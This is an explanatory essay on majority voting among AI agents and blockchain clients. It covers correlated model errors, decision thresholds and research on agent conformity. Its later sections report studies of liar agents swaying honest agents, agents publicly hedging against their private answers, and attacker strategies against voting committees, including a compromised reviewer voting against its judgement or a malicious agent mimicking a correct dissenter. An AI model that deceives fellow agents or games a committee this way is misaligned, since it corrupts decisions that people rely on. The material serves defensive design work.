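No single execution client now has two thirds of the main network. In mid-2026, Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics* counted 5,515 nodes, of which 37% ran Geth, 27% Nethermind, 16% Reth, 12% Besu and 5% Erigon. In early 2024, 84% of validators used Geth, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*. At that time, an error in Geth alone could have finalised an invalid block.

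However, Geth, Nethermind and Besu together still account for about 75% of nodes. Their share of the stake may be higher, because one node can run thousands of validators. In *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*, dataalways attributed 46% of a sample of 377 blocks from December 2025 to Geth, 31% to Nethermind and 17% to Besu, a total of 94%. If the three teams made the same mistake again, their clients would probably outvote the rest again.

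The most prominent client bug since Holesky affected Prysm on 4 December 2025. Nearly all nodes running Prysm exhausted their resources while processing certain votes, according to its *Mainnet postmortems*. Operators fixed this by restarting with a different setting. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* attributes about 15% of the following week's slots to proposers who used only Prysm, well below the third that can stop finality by not voting. Prysm's nodes failed by dropping out, which the two-thirds rule handles well, whereas the faulty nodes on Holesky kept running and voted for an invalid block.

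### When there is no address to look up

The argument on Holesky ended quickly because the correct address was written down and did not depend on anybody's judgement. Some questions that AI systems vote on can be settled in the same way. If several agents disagree about whether a program passes a set of tests, anyone can rerun the tests, and a lone dissenter can point to a test that fails.

Many questions put to AI systems cannot be settled by checking a specification. Four hospitals' models may disagree about whether a scan shows an early tumour, and they have to return a verdict before a biopsy or the patient's health a year later might settle it. AI systems could copy the abstention proposal fairly easily, because they can notice a disagreement without knowing who is right. The repair would be much harder to copy, because it began with developers who could tell which side had broken the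 rule.

Holesky also had two clients, Erigon and Reth, that got the address right. If their teams had made the same mistake as the other three, no client would have rejected the block and the network would have finalised it within minutes. The first sign of trouble might have been a complaint from someone who had paid a deposit and never become a validator.

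## Why AI systems make the same mistakes

Three of the five client teams on Holesky made the same mistake because they had worked from the same incomplete specification. Language models can also share a mistake, either by making it separately or by adopting one another's answers in a discussion. Both can lead to a *majority error*, in which enough nodes to win the vote have the same wrong answer.

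### What a majority vote can achieve

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gives its classical form. A group votes on a question with two possible answers. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters err independently, so that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

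Suppose seven hospitals each have a model that says whether a scan shows a tumour. Each model is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the others'. The majority is wrong if at least four models are wrong. There are 35 ways to choose four models out of seven, and each has probability 0.2⁴ × 0.8³, so exactly four are wrong 2.87% of the time. Five are wrong 0.43% of the time, and six or seven 0.04%. The total is about 3.3%, compared with 20% for a single model. With 21 models it would be about 0.1%.

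The result depends on how accurate the models are and whether their errors are independent. If each of the seven models were right only 40% of the time, with independent errors, the majority would be right just 29% of the time, which is worse than a single model. If all seven were right 80% of the time but always made the same mistakes, the vote would be wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single model.

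Real models usually fall between independence and complete overlap. Their errors are *correlated*, which means that they fall on the same cases more often than independent errors would. The effect on a vote follows from a short calculation. Let *Xᵢ* be 1 if voter *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). If the average correlation between two voters is *ρ*, their average covariance is *ρp*(1 − *p*). The variance of the number of right votes is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances:

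*Np*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρp*(1 − *p*).

The share of right votes is that number divided by *N*, so its variance is the sum divided by *N*²:

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*).

Adding voters shrinks only the term (1 − *ρ*)/*N*, so the variance never falls below *ρp*(1 − *p*). The table shows the standard deviation of the vote share (the square root of its variance) for voters who are right 80% of the time. The correlation of 0.39 comes from a test of nine language models, described below.

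| Voters | Standard deviation if *ρ* = 0 | Standard deviation if *ρ* = 0.39 | Independent voters with the same spread as the correlated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | 40 points | 1 |
| 7 | 15.1 | 27.6 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 25.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 25.0 | 2.6 |

The last column is *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), which never exceeds 1/*ρ*. Even with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones (*Odds Law*, 2026).

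If some questions are merely harder than others, and every voter is still more likely to be right than wrong on each, a large enough majority is almost always right, even if the vote share stops settling down as voters are added. More voters cannot help on questions where most voters lean towards the wrong answer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that such errors can also change the best voting threshold.

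### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in 1986, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the test with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

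In the original experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They did not communicate with one another, and every program passed 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of them, far more often than if the programs had failed independently. Most of these shared failures came from a few kinds of mistake, especially in geometric calculations.

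Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his colleagues objected that the students had not followed a strict enough development process. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether failures were independent and had not concluded that the method was useless. Les Hatton later showed that several versions can be more reliable than one even when their failures are correlated.

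Eckhardt and Lee explained why programs may not fail independently even when their programmers never spoke to each other. Suppose each program fails on 1% of inputs. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. But if all the failures occur within a difficult 2% of inputs, where each program fails half the time, two programs fail together on 0.5% of inputs, which is fifty times as often.

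Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents running 23 models, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the same kind of entrance test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

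Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found that the average group failed on 131 inputs, compared with 387 for the average single program. About 68% of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs, because the 115 expected coincidences are spread over 1,128 pairs of programs and a group of three contains only three pairs.

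### How much language models' errors overlap

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This average overstates the overlap if it includes questions that only one model missed, but the results of a vote among the models also suggest shared errors. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, yet the vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

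Some of the shared failures came from the test itself. Two of the ten hardest questions depended on an official document that the models had not received, and another concerned a court ruling newer than their training data. The models also tended to choose a specific option when the right answer was "both" or "none of the above".

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, asked three models how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. Each model was right 81% to 82% of the time, and the majority was right 82.93% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

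All three models received the same search results, so they also shared any gaps in them. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in a certain season. He had, but none of the ten sources named him among the hosts, so all three models answered "no". In another case, all three models interpreted the evidence too cautiously. The sources pointed to large enough cuts to the US health programme Medicaid, but every model answered "no" because no source stated outright that the bill had become law.

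In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven model families on pairs of sentences. The models had to judge whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs and on a set where models had to choose the likelier explanation of an event.

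The table compares the votes in these studies with the best single model and with what independent errors would have given, in per cent.

| Test | Models | Best single model | Vote | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5 | 84.3 | about 98 |
| Prediction markets | 3 | 82.4 | 82.9 | about 91 |
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 71.8 | 72.0 | about 94 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 84.2 | 77.7 | about 92 |
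| Likelier explanation | 9 | 91.2 | 88.7 | about 96 |

The 98% figure for Colombian law assumes 15 independent models, each right 74.6% of the time, which is the group's average. Shared errors do not account for the whole gap between the vote and the best model, because the vote also gave the weakest model, which was right 57.7% of the time, as much weight as the best. In Kohli's tests, corrections such as giving accurate models more weight closed at most 11% of the gap to independence, even when the method could use the right answers.

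Kohli's figures probably overstate how often the models were wrong. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the questions came from those that people disagreed on most. On such questions, nine models may share a defensible reading that most people did not choose.

### Whether different developers make different mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons, covering more than 350 models from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. It measures how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

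Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. A typical pair with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since two accurate models that both give the true answer are then counted as sharing an error.

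Similarly, on questions of Colombian law, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from the same developer as Opus. But this comparison includes right answers as well as wrong ones, so two strong models look alike partly because both are usually right.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. It suggests that the errors are similar because the models learned from much of the same internet text, went through similar training on human feedback and have similar architectures. But the correlations are partly a result of measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who give every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even though they share no particular mistake.

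Models from one developer do not always miss the same questions. *Feedback Friction* (2025) compared three of Meta's Llama models. Of the questions that at least one model missed, all three missed 36% in competition mathematics (5 of 14), 7% in difficult science questions and under 1% in five-digit multiplication. A federation would therefore learn more about shared mistakes by testing models on its own kind of question than by counting how many companies made them.

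### When a vote still helps

Voting helps a federation that does not know which of its models is best. On the Colombian questions, the vote scored almost ten points above the average model and beat 11 of the 15. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help holds only in comparison with the few strongest models.

A majority vote can also be more accurate than every member if the members are about equally accurate and enough of their mistakes differ. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* combined three methods for identifying which speakers at city council meetings were members of the public. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it. The majority was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single method.

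Unanimity is good evidence that an answer is right, but weaker evidence than it would be if the models erred independently. When Kota's three models agreed, they were right 88.3% of the time, compared with about 99% for independent models of the same accuracy. When they also reported high confidence, which happened on nearly half of all questions, they were right 97.9% of the time.

### How agents adopt one another's answers

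Voters' errors stop being independent once the voters copy one another. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) measured how strongly language-model agents follow a majority when there is no right answer. This is the study ScienceAlert described, and *Science Advances* published it in 2026. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary options. The researchers then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others had chosen, and asked it to choose again.

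The probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½(tanh(*βm*) + 1),

where *m* is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, and *β* is the *majority force*. Suppose 60% of agents hold the first option, so *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 1, an agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, and the majority barely changes. If *β* is 2, it does so about 69% of the time, and the majority grows. Larger groups need a stronger force to reach complete agreement.

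With 50 agents, groups running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agreed completely in all 20 runs, while groups running the weaker Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened as the group grew. Agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, but only at around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The preprint's simulation of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents was run only once.

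*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that these limits arise because agents have trouble noticing a narrow majority in a long list. Its evidence is that agents followed a 75% majority at every group size. The cause remains unclear, however, because De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference between models in simple counting tests.

In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) mentions two later preprints that suggest the tendency to follow a majority can lead models to accept wrong answers. Flint and colleagues found that interaction can strengthen a bias that individual models already have, create a new one or reverse their initial preference.

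### What agents say and what they answer in private

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested whether an agent that gives in to a majority still works out the basis for its original answer. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. After the agent answered correctly, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the agent answered again. Depending on the model, between 8% and 90% of agents switched to the wrong answer.

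Ni and Zou then looked for the middle step, "Spain" in this example, in the models' internal activity. They used the *Jacobian lens*, a tool that translates this activity into words the model is poised to produce. In agents that had given in, the right middle step appeared among the top 100 words more often than an unrelated one did. The difference was 85 percentage points for one model, 22 and 24 for two others, and only 3 for Llama 3.1. When Ni and Zou hid the agent's first answer from it, the difference was at least 25 points for all four models.

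This shows only that the agents could still compute the step behind their original answers, not that they believed those answers. Hiding one model's first answer from it also raised its rate of giving in from 8% to 89%. Designers of agent discussions may therefore affect the outcome just by choosing whether agents can see what they said earlier.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Believed but Not Said*. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them kept arguing for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked every honest agent for its answer. With no liars, 0.6% of honest agents ended with the false answer. One liar raised this to 44.8% and three raised it to 60.5%, although a Byzantine protocol with ten nodes can withstand three liars.

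With three liars, honest agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7%. They often hedged or ignored the claim instead. Agents that still gave the right answer in private openly rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their turns. The false answer also spread between honest agents. An agent had a 9% chance of adopting it in the next round if no other honest agent had done so, and a 66% chance if five or more had.

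The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Huang and colleagues included the last five rounds of discussion when they questioned agents privately, so the liars could influence the private answers too. Neither study measured both private answers and internal activity, so an agent might give the false answer in private while its internal activity still contained the intermediate step behind the right one. Ni and Zou's agents also had to complete a factual statement in front of a unanimous majority, whereas Huang and colleagues' agents faced a persistent minority and could avoid committing themselves. The transcript of a discussion can therefore make a false answer look either more or less widely accepted than it is.

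### When discussion adds evidence

Discussion helps less when everyone already has the same evidence. Kota also let the three models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers, and the majority was then right only 76.1% of the time. The study's counts do not support Kota's explanation that persuasive but wrong arguments were to blame. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, so their answers must already have been less accurate before the discussion, for some other reason.

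If each agent holds different evidence, discussion can help a lot, as it did in Gao's tasks. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents partial views of an object's movements, which together showed where it ended up. One agent that had seen the last move was honest in half of the runs and lied in the others, and the researchers counted the votes of the other four. Before the agents shared anything, no group had at least three votes for the right place. By the end, 72.5% of groups did when everyone was honest, compared with 14.2% when one agent lied. About half of the groups that failed in the runs with a liar settled on the liar's location, and the rest had no majority.

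Some of these failures may have come from a lack of evidence rather than errors of reasoning. In a third of the stories, the liar invented an extra move after the real last one, and the other agents may have had no evidence against it. Adding three agents with no evidence of their own to the discussion cut wrong majorities by 90%, but the groups became undecided instead of finding the right place.

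In another test with GPT-5.5, the liar made its false statement and left before the discussion began. A majority still reached the right answer 46.7 percentage points less often than when the same agent left without giving evidence. The honest agents kept passing on the false account, so expelling the liar after it had spoken was too late.

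## How many approvals a decision should need

Before a federation acts on a claim, it must decide how many approvals are enough. This number, the *decision threshold*, is separate from the quorum threshold. Suppose the ten nodes of the shipment record each review a request to release a shipment. With a quorum threshold of seven, they can agree on a single list of the reviews. They then apply a fixed rule to the list, such as "release if at least eight approve" or "release if at least four approve".

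While the quorum threshold allows for nodes that send false messages or stop responding, the decision threshold has to allow for honest reviewers who misjudge the case and for the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### Two kinds of mistake

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) examines this choice in economic organisations by comparing two kinds. In a *hierarchy*, a proposal goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval from any unit is enough. Requiring unanimity blocks nearly all bad proposals but also many good ones, while requiring only one approval lets through nearly all good proposals but also many bad ones.

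*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyzes committees of *n* members that accept a proposal if at least *k* approve. A simple majority is the best rule if members are as likely to reject a good proposal as to approve a bad one and the expected gains from good proposals equal the expected losses from bad ones. The worse the proposals are on average, the more approvals the committee should require. A larger committee should also require more approvals, but the increase should be smaller than the number of members added.

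In their 1984 paper, they judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be more plausible in an economy. That judgement does not apply to the vaccine, because using a spoiled dose can do far more harm than wasting a good one.

### Counting what the mistakes cost

Haifeng Li and Mo Hai apply the committee model to AI in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They measure a committee's loss as

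*R* = (1 − *A*_good) + *κA*_bad,

where *A*_good is the probability that the committee accepts a good proposal and *A*_bad the probability that it accepts a bad one. The number *κ* is the odds that a proposal is bad, weighted by the costs of the two mistakes:

*κ* = (share of bad proposals × cost of accepting one) / (share of good proposals × cost of rejecting one).

A committee that rejects everything has a loss of 1. Suppose there are ten sound shipments for every spoiled one. Then *κ* is 1 if releasing a spoiled shipment is ten times as bad as destroying a sound one, and 4 if it is forty times as bad.

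Now suppose five AI systems review each release independently, and each approves 80% of the sound shipments and 25% of the spoiled ones.

| Approvals required | Sound shipments released | Spoiled shipments released | Loss if *κ* = 1 | Loss if *κ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 76.3% | 0.763 | 3.051 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 36.7% | 0.374 | 1.475 |
| 3 | 94.2% | 10.4% | 0.161 | 0.472 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 1.6% | 0.278 | 0.325 |
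| 5 | 32.8% | 0.1% | 0.673 | 0.676 |

Three approvals are best if *κ* is 1, and four if it is 4. Raising the threshold from three to four changes the outcome only for shipments with exactly three approvals, which make up 20.5% of sound shipments and 8.8% of spoiled ones. Four is therefore better than three once *κ* exceeds 20.5/8.8, or about 2.3. By the same calculation, five approvals are best only when *κ* exceeds 28.

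The federation does not need to know *κ* exactly. If it knows only that *κ* is between 5 and 20, it should still require four approvals. Li and Hai suggest estimating the share of bad proposals from past cases that somebody has since checked. The ratio of the costs is a value judgement, and the hospital and the trucking company may well disagree about it.

In the table, all five systems review every shipment. Reviews can instead run one after another, as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, where the first rejection ends the process. Under a unanimity rule, a spoiled shipment would then get 1.3 reviews on average and a sound one 3.4. This takes fewer reviews but more time than having all five systems review at once.

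### When reviewers share their errors

To model shared errors, Li and Hai give each reviewer a score for each proposal:

*Zᵢ* = √*ρ* *W* + √(1 − *ρ*) *εᵢ*.

*W* is a random number shared by all reviewers of that proposal, which could represent the effect of a misleading data file, and *εᵢ* is reviewer *i*'s own random number. Both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reviewer approves if the score is at most Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most *x*. Each reviewer then approves with probability *p*, whatever the value of *ρ*.

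Here *ρ* is the correlation between the scores, which is higher than the correlation between the votes. For reviewers who are right 80% of the time, a *ρ* of 0.58 gives their errors a correlation of about 0.35, close to the 0.39 that Kohli found among nine models.

The model shows how far a majority vote can reduce errors. Let *p* now be the probability that one reviewer is right, with larger scores meaning a wrong answer. For any given *W*, the reviewers err independently, so a very large committee decides whichever way its members lean. They lean the wrong way when √*ρ* *W* is greater than Φ⁻¹(*p*), which happens with probability

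Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*).

With *p* = 0.8 and *ρ* = 0.58, the error rate of a majority vote with unlimited reviewers is Φ(−0.842/0.762), or about 13.5%. A single reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, so adding reviewers can remove only about a third of the errors. If reviewers were independent, as Condorcet assumed, the error rate would fall to zero.

Correlation can also change the best threshold. The next table repeats the five-reviewer example with *ρ* = 0.6 for both sound and spoiled shipments.

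| Approvals required | Sound shipments released | Spoiled shipments released | Loss if *κ* = 1 | Loss if *κ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.3% | 33.5% | 0.422 | 1.428 |
| 3 | 84.0% | 21.2% | 0.372 | 1.010 |
| 4 | 73.3% | 12.3% | 0.390 | 0.759 |
| 5 | 55.0% | 5.4% | 0.504 | 0.666 |

If *κ* is 4, the committee should require all five approvals instead of four. Unanimity lets through more than fifty times as many spoiled shipments as it did with independent reviewers, but it is still the best rule. Requiring only three approvals would be slightly worse than destroying every shipment without review.

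### When unanimous approval is a warning

As long as errors are equally correlated on good and bad proposals, each further approval makes it more likely that a proposal is good. This can fail if reviewers share their errors mainly on bad proposals. Suppose nine reviewers each approve 75% of good proposals, independently of one another. They will then unanimously approve only 7.5% of good proposals. If they tend to approve the same bad proposals, a unanimous vote may be a sign that they have all made the same mistake. Li and Hai give an example with nine reviewers in which eight approvals are stronger evidence that a proposal is good than nine.

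*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows the same effect with a police line-up. It assumes that a witness normally picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But in 1% of line-ups, something makes the suspect stand out, and each witness picks that person 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect was equally likely to be guilty or innocent beforehand, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. Ten unanimous witnesses raise it to only about 59%, because ten honest witnesses would rarely all agree unless the line-up was biased.

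Gunn and colleagues cite a precedent from the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges. Conviction took at least 13 votes, but if all 23 judges voted to convict, the court acquitted the defendant. The researchers suggest that other decision rules may need an upper threshold as well as a lower one.

An upper threshold would be a poor default for AI systems. Li and Hai found nearly the same average correlation between models on good and bad cases, although some pairs shared more errors on the bad ones. Kota's three models were also right more often when they agreed. A federation whose reviewers all rely on one data file could reasonably run an extra check when approval is unanimous, but it would need evidence about its own reviewers before rejecting decisions for being unanimous.

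### A test with 28 models

Li and Hai tested their model on 174,384 votes from 28 language models. Twenty were open-weight models from ten families, and the other eight included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models had to approve or reject items in four tasks:

- 400 claims, each with a sentence of evidence that supported or refuted it
- 400 solutions to mathematics problems, half of them with a planted arithmetic error
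- 357 short programs, 157 of them with a change that made them fail a test
- 400 answers to questions, some of them true and the others common misconceptions

Each model voted on every item four times, three of them with some randomness in its output.

Repeated runs of one model had a median correlation of 1.00, so asking the same model three times and taking the majority reduced the loss by only 0.001. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Once the researchers adjusted for the models' ability and the task, pairs from the same family did not clearly share more errors than other pairs.

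The researchers used half the items to estimate each model's error rates and the correlations. They then chose thresholds for committees of three to nine voters, with values of *κ* from 0.25 to 4, and measured the losses on the other half.

| Threshold | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Chosen from costs and error rates, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Chosen from costs, error rates and correlations | 50.77 |

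About 82% of the improvement came from accounting for costs and error rates, and the other 18% from modelling the correlations. The two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, but evidently this often mattered little. Correlations were more useful for predicting how well a committee would do. Predictions that included them explained 96.7% of the variation in losses, compared with 84.0% for predictions that assumed independence.

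A federation with little data should therefore start by estimating *κ* and how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake. A better threshold is unlikely to help much if all the reviewers are copies of one model. The best method reduced the loss by 2% for such committees, compared with 20% for committees of different models.

Enlarging the committee from 3 models to 25 under majority rule was no substitute for changing the number of approvals required. It reduced the loss by 0.05 to 0.07 in three tasks but raised it by 0.025 in mathematics, where many of the small models did little better than guessing.

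All these results come from tasks with known answers, and the items used to choose thresholds came from the same collections as the items used to test them. A federation whose cases change over time, or whose answers nobody ever checks, cannot estimate its error rates this way. The models also had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. In a smaller test, step-by-step reasoning seemed to lower the correlations among open-weight models. It made no clear difference among the eight other models, though the comparison covered few pairs.

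### Reviewers that approve too much

The best threshold can be far from a majority when reviewers lean strongly one way. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written for students on 366 faulty programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

The researchers used the votes to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and compared the estimates with human ratings for six models. The largest error was 4.8 percentage points with a simple majority and 2.8 points when four rejections were enough to block a piece of feedback. The four-rejection rule still caught only 31% of the invalid feedback, up from 19% with a simple majority, because often fewer than four judges had noticed anything wrong. The researchers also needed human ratings to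 find that four was the best number.

When votes are missing, a rule that counts rejections can give a different result from one that counts approvals. If all 14 judges vote, "four rejections block" means the same as "eleven approvals are needed". With ten approvals, two rejections and two missing votes, the item passes under the first wording and fails under the second. Nearly 10% of the judges' verdicts were missing at first, mostly because of badly formatted output, and the majority rule's largest error was then 14.8 points. In a federation, silent nodes can block a release if the rule counts approvals, but their silence amounts to consent if it counts rejections.

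### An attacker who knows the threshold

Li and Hai's voters were not trying to defeat the committee. Suppose *κ* is 4 and an attacker controls one of the five reviewers in the first example, where errors are independent. That reviewer can approve everything, reject everything, or judge honestly and then vote the opposite way. The table shows the federation's loss in each case.

| Approvals required | No attack | Always approves | Always rejects | Votes against its own judgement |
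|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.472 | 1.074 | 0.384 | 0.986 |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.384 | 0.606 | 0.665 |
| 5 | 0.676 | 0.606 | 1.000 | 0.930 |

The attacker's most damaging strategy depends on the threshold. If the federation requires three approvals, the attacker does the most damage by approving everything. If it requires five, the attacker does the most damage by rejecting everything, which stops all releases. An attacker who guesses the threshold wrongly may help the federation. If the rule is three out of five and the attacker always rejects, three of the four honest reviewers must approve, which is stricter and, at this value of *κ*, better. Requiring four approvals limits the worst case to 0.665, so in this example the best threshold without an attacker is also the safest with one.

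Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, studied sensors that report yes or no to a central computer. They proved that if a small enough share of the sensors is compromised, one of these three strategies is always the attacker's best choice against a majority rule. If the computer knows the attacker's strategy, it can recalculate its threshold. But no threshold helps if half the sensors are compromised and always reverse their judgements, the same limit that applies to robust aggregation rules.

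A reviewer that reliably votes the wrong way is useful once the federation has identified it. The best weight for an independent reviewer who is right with probability *μ* is log(*μ*/(1 − *μ*)), which is negative when *μ* is below one half. In its experiments with a persistent liar, *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) estimated *μ* at about 0.2 for the liar and 0.6 for the honest agents. These values give the liar's approval a weight of −1.39 and each honest approval a weight of +0.41, so the liar's approval is stronger evidence against an answer than three honest approvals are for it.

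An attacker who expects this can vote at random instead. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (2015) points out that if an attacker reverses half of the reports at random, the centre gains nothing by inverting them. It therefore treats the choice of attack and the choice of rule as a game in which each side must anticipate the other.

An attacker that can submit proposals may not need to control any reviewer. With four approvals required and independent errors, a spoiled shipment gets through 1.6% of the time. If the attacker can keep resubmitting it with altered paperwork, and each version gets a fresh set of independent reviews, 45 attempts give a better-than-even chance of success. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, six attempts are enough. Such attempts also raise the share of bad proposals, so a value of *κ* estimated from past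 cases would be too low. The federation would then need a stricter threshold and a limit on how often anyone may resubmit the same shipment.

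## Ways to let a correct minority change the outcome

No threshold favours a correct dissenter over a mistaken one. To favour the correct one, a federation needs information beyond the votes, such as the reasoning behind each answer or a proof that anyone can check.

### How often the lone agent is right

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a vote overrules a correct minority. Three agents, running models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered 1,754 questions from six standard tests, discussed each one for two rounds and voted. They split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the lone agent was right in 175 of those splits (25.5%). That share ranged from 14% on questions about pronoun reference to 47% on common-sense questions.

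The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions. Always siding with the lone agent would have corrected 175 answers and spoiled the other 511, lowering accuracy by 19.2 percentage points. (He et al. count all 511 as spoiled, although both sides may have been wrong in some of them.) Overturning a vote therefore makes sense only on evidence that appears at least three times as often when the lone agent is right as when it is wrong.

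He and colleagues look for such evidence in 22 features extracted from the record of the discussion. Ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the lone agent kept its answer throughout, whether it brought new arguments and how often other agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the pattern of votes. For the remaining eight, GPT-4o assesses the reasoning on both sides without seeing the correct answer. A classifier built from many small decision trees, trained on split votes with known answers, then estimates the probability that the lone agent is right. The system overturns the vote only if this probability exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.60 for school mathematics to 0.94 for the pronoun questions.

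The classifier overturned 48 votes, 39 of them rightly, and gained 1.71 points out of a possible 10. All 11 mathematics votes it overturned were wrong, probably because an agent that finds an arithmetic error leaves clear traces in the discussion. When GPT-4o read each discussion and picked the answer itself, it corrected 70 wrong answers but changed 94 correct ones to wrong ones. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the other models. But GPT-4o also had no threshold limiting when it could overturn a vote, and it overturned more than three times as many as the classifier.

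The gain of 1.71 points is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose each test's threshold using the same predictions on which they measured the gain, and one test had only 33 splits. The best single threshold for all six tests gained 1.08 points. A federation would also need a stock of past disagreements with known answers.

In six of the nine wrong reversals, the lone agent was mistaken but behaved like a correct one, keeping its position and offering arguments that looked independent. A malicious agent could do the same on purpose.

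### Auditing the reasoning where answers diverge

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, present AgentAuditor, a system that examines the agents' arguments. It divides each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, producing a tree in which agents share a path until their reasoning differs. At each fork, a language model called the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. It checks facts, arithmetic and logic, and whether the agents respected the conditions in the question or added assumptions.

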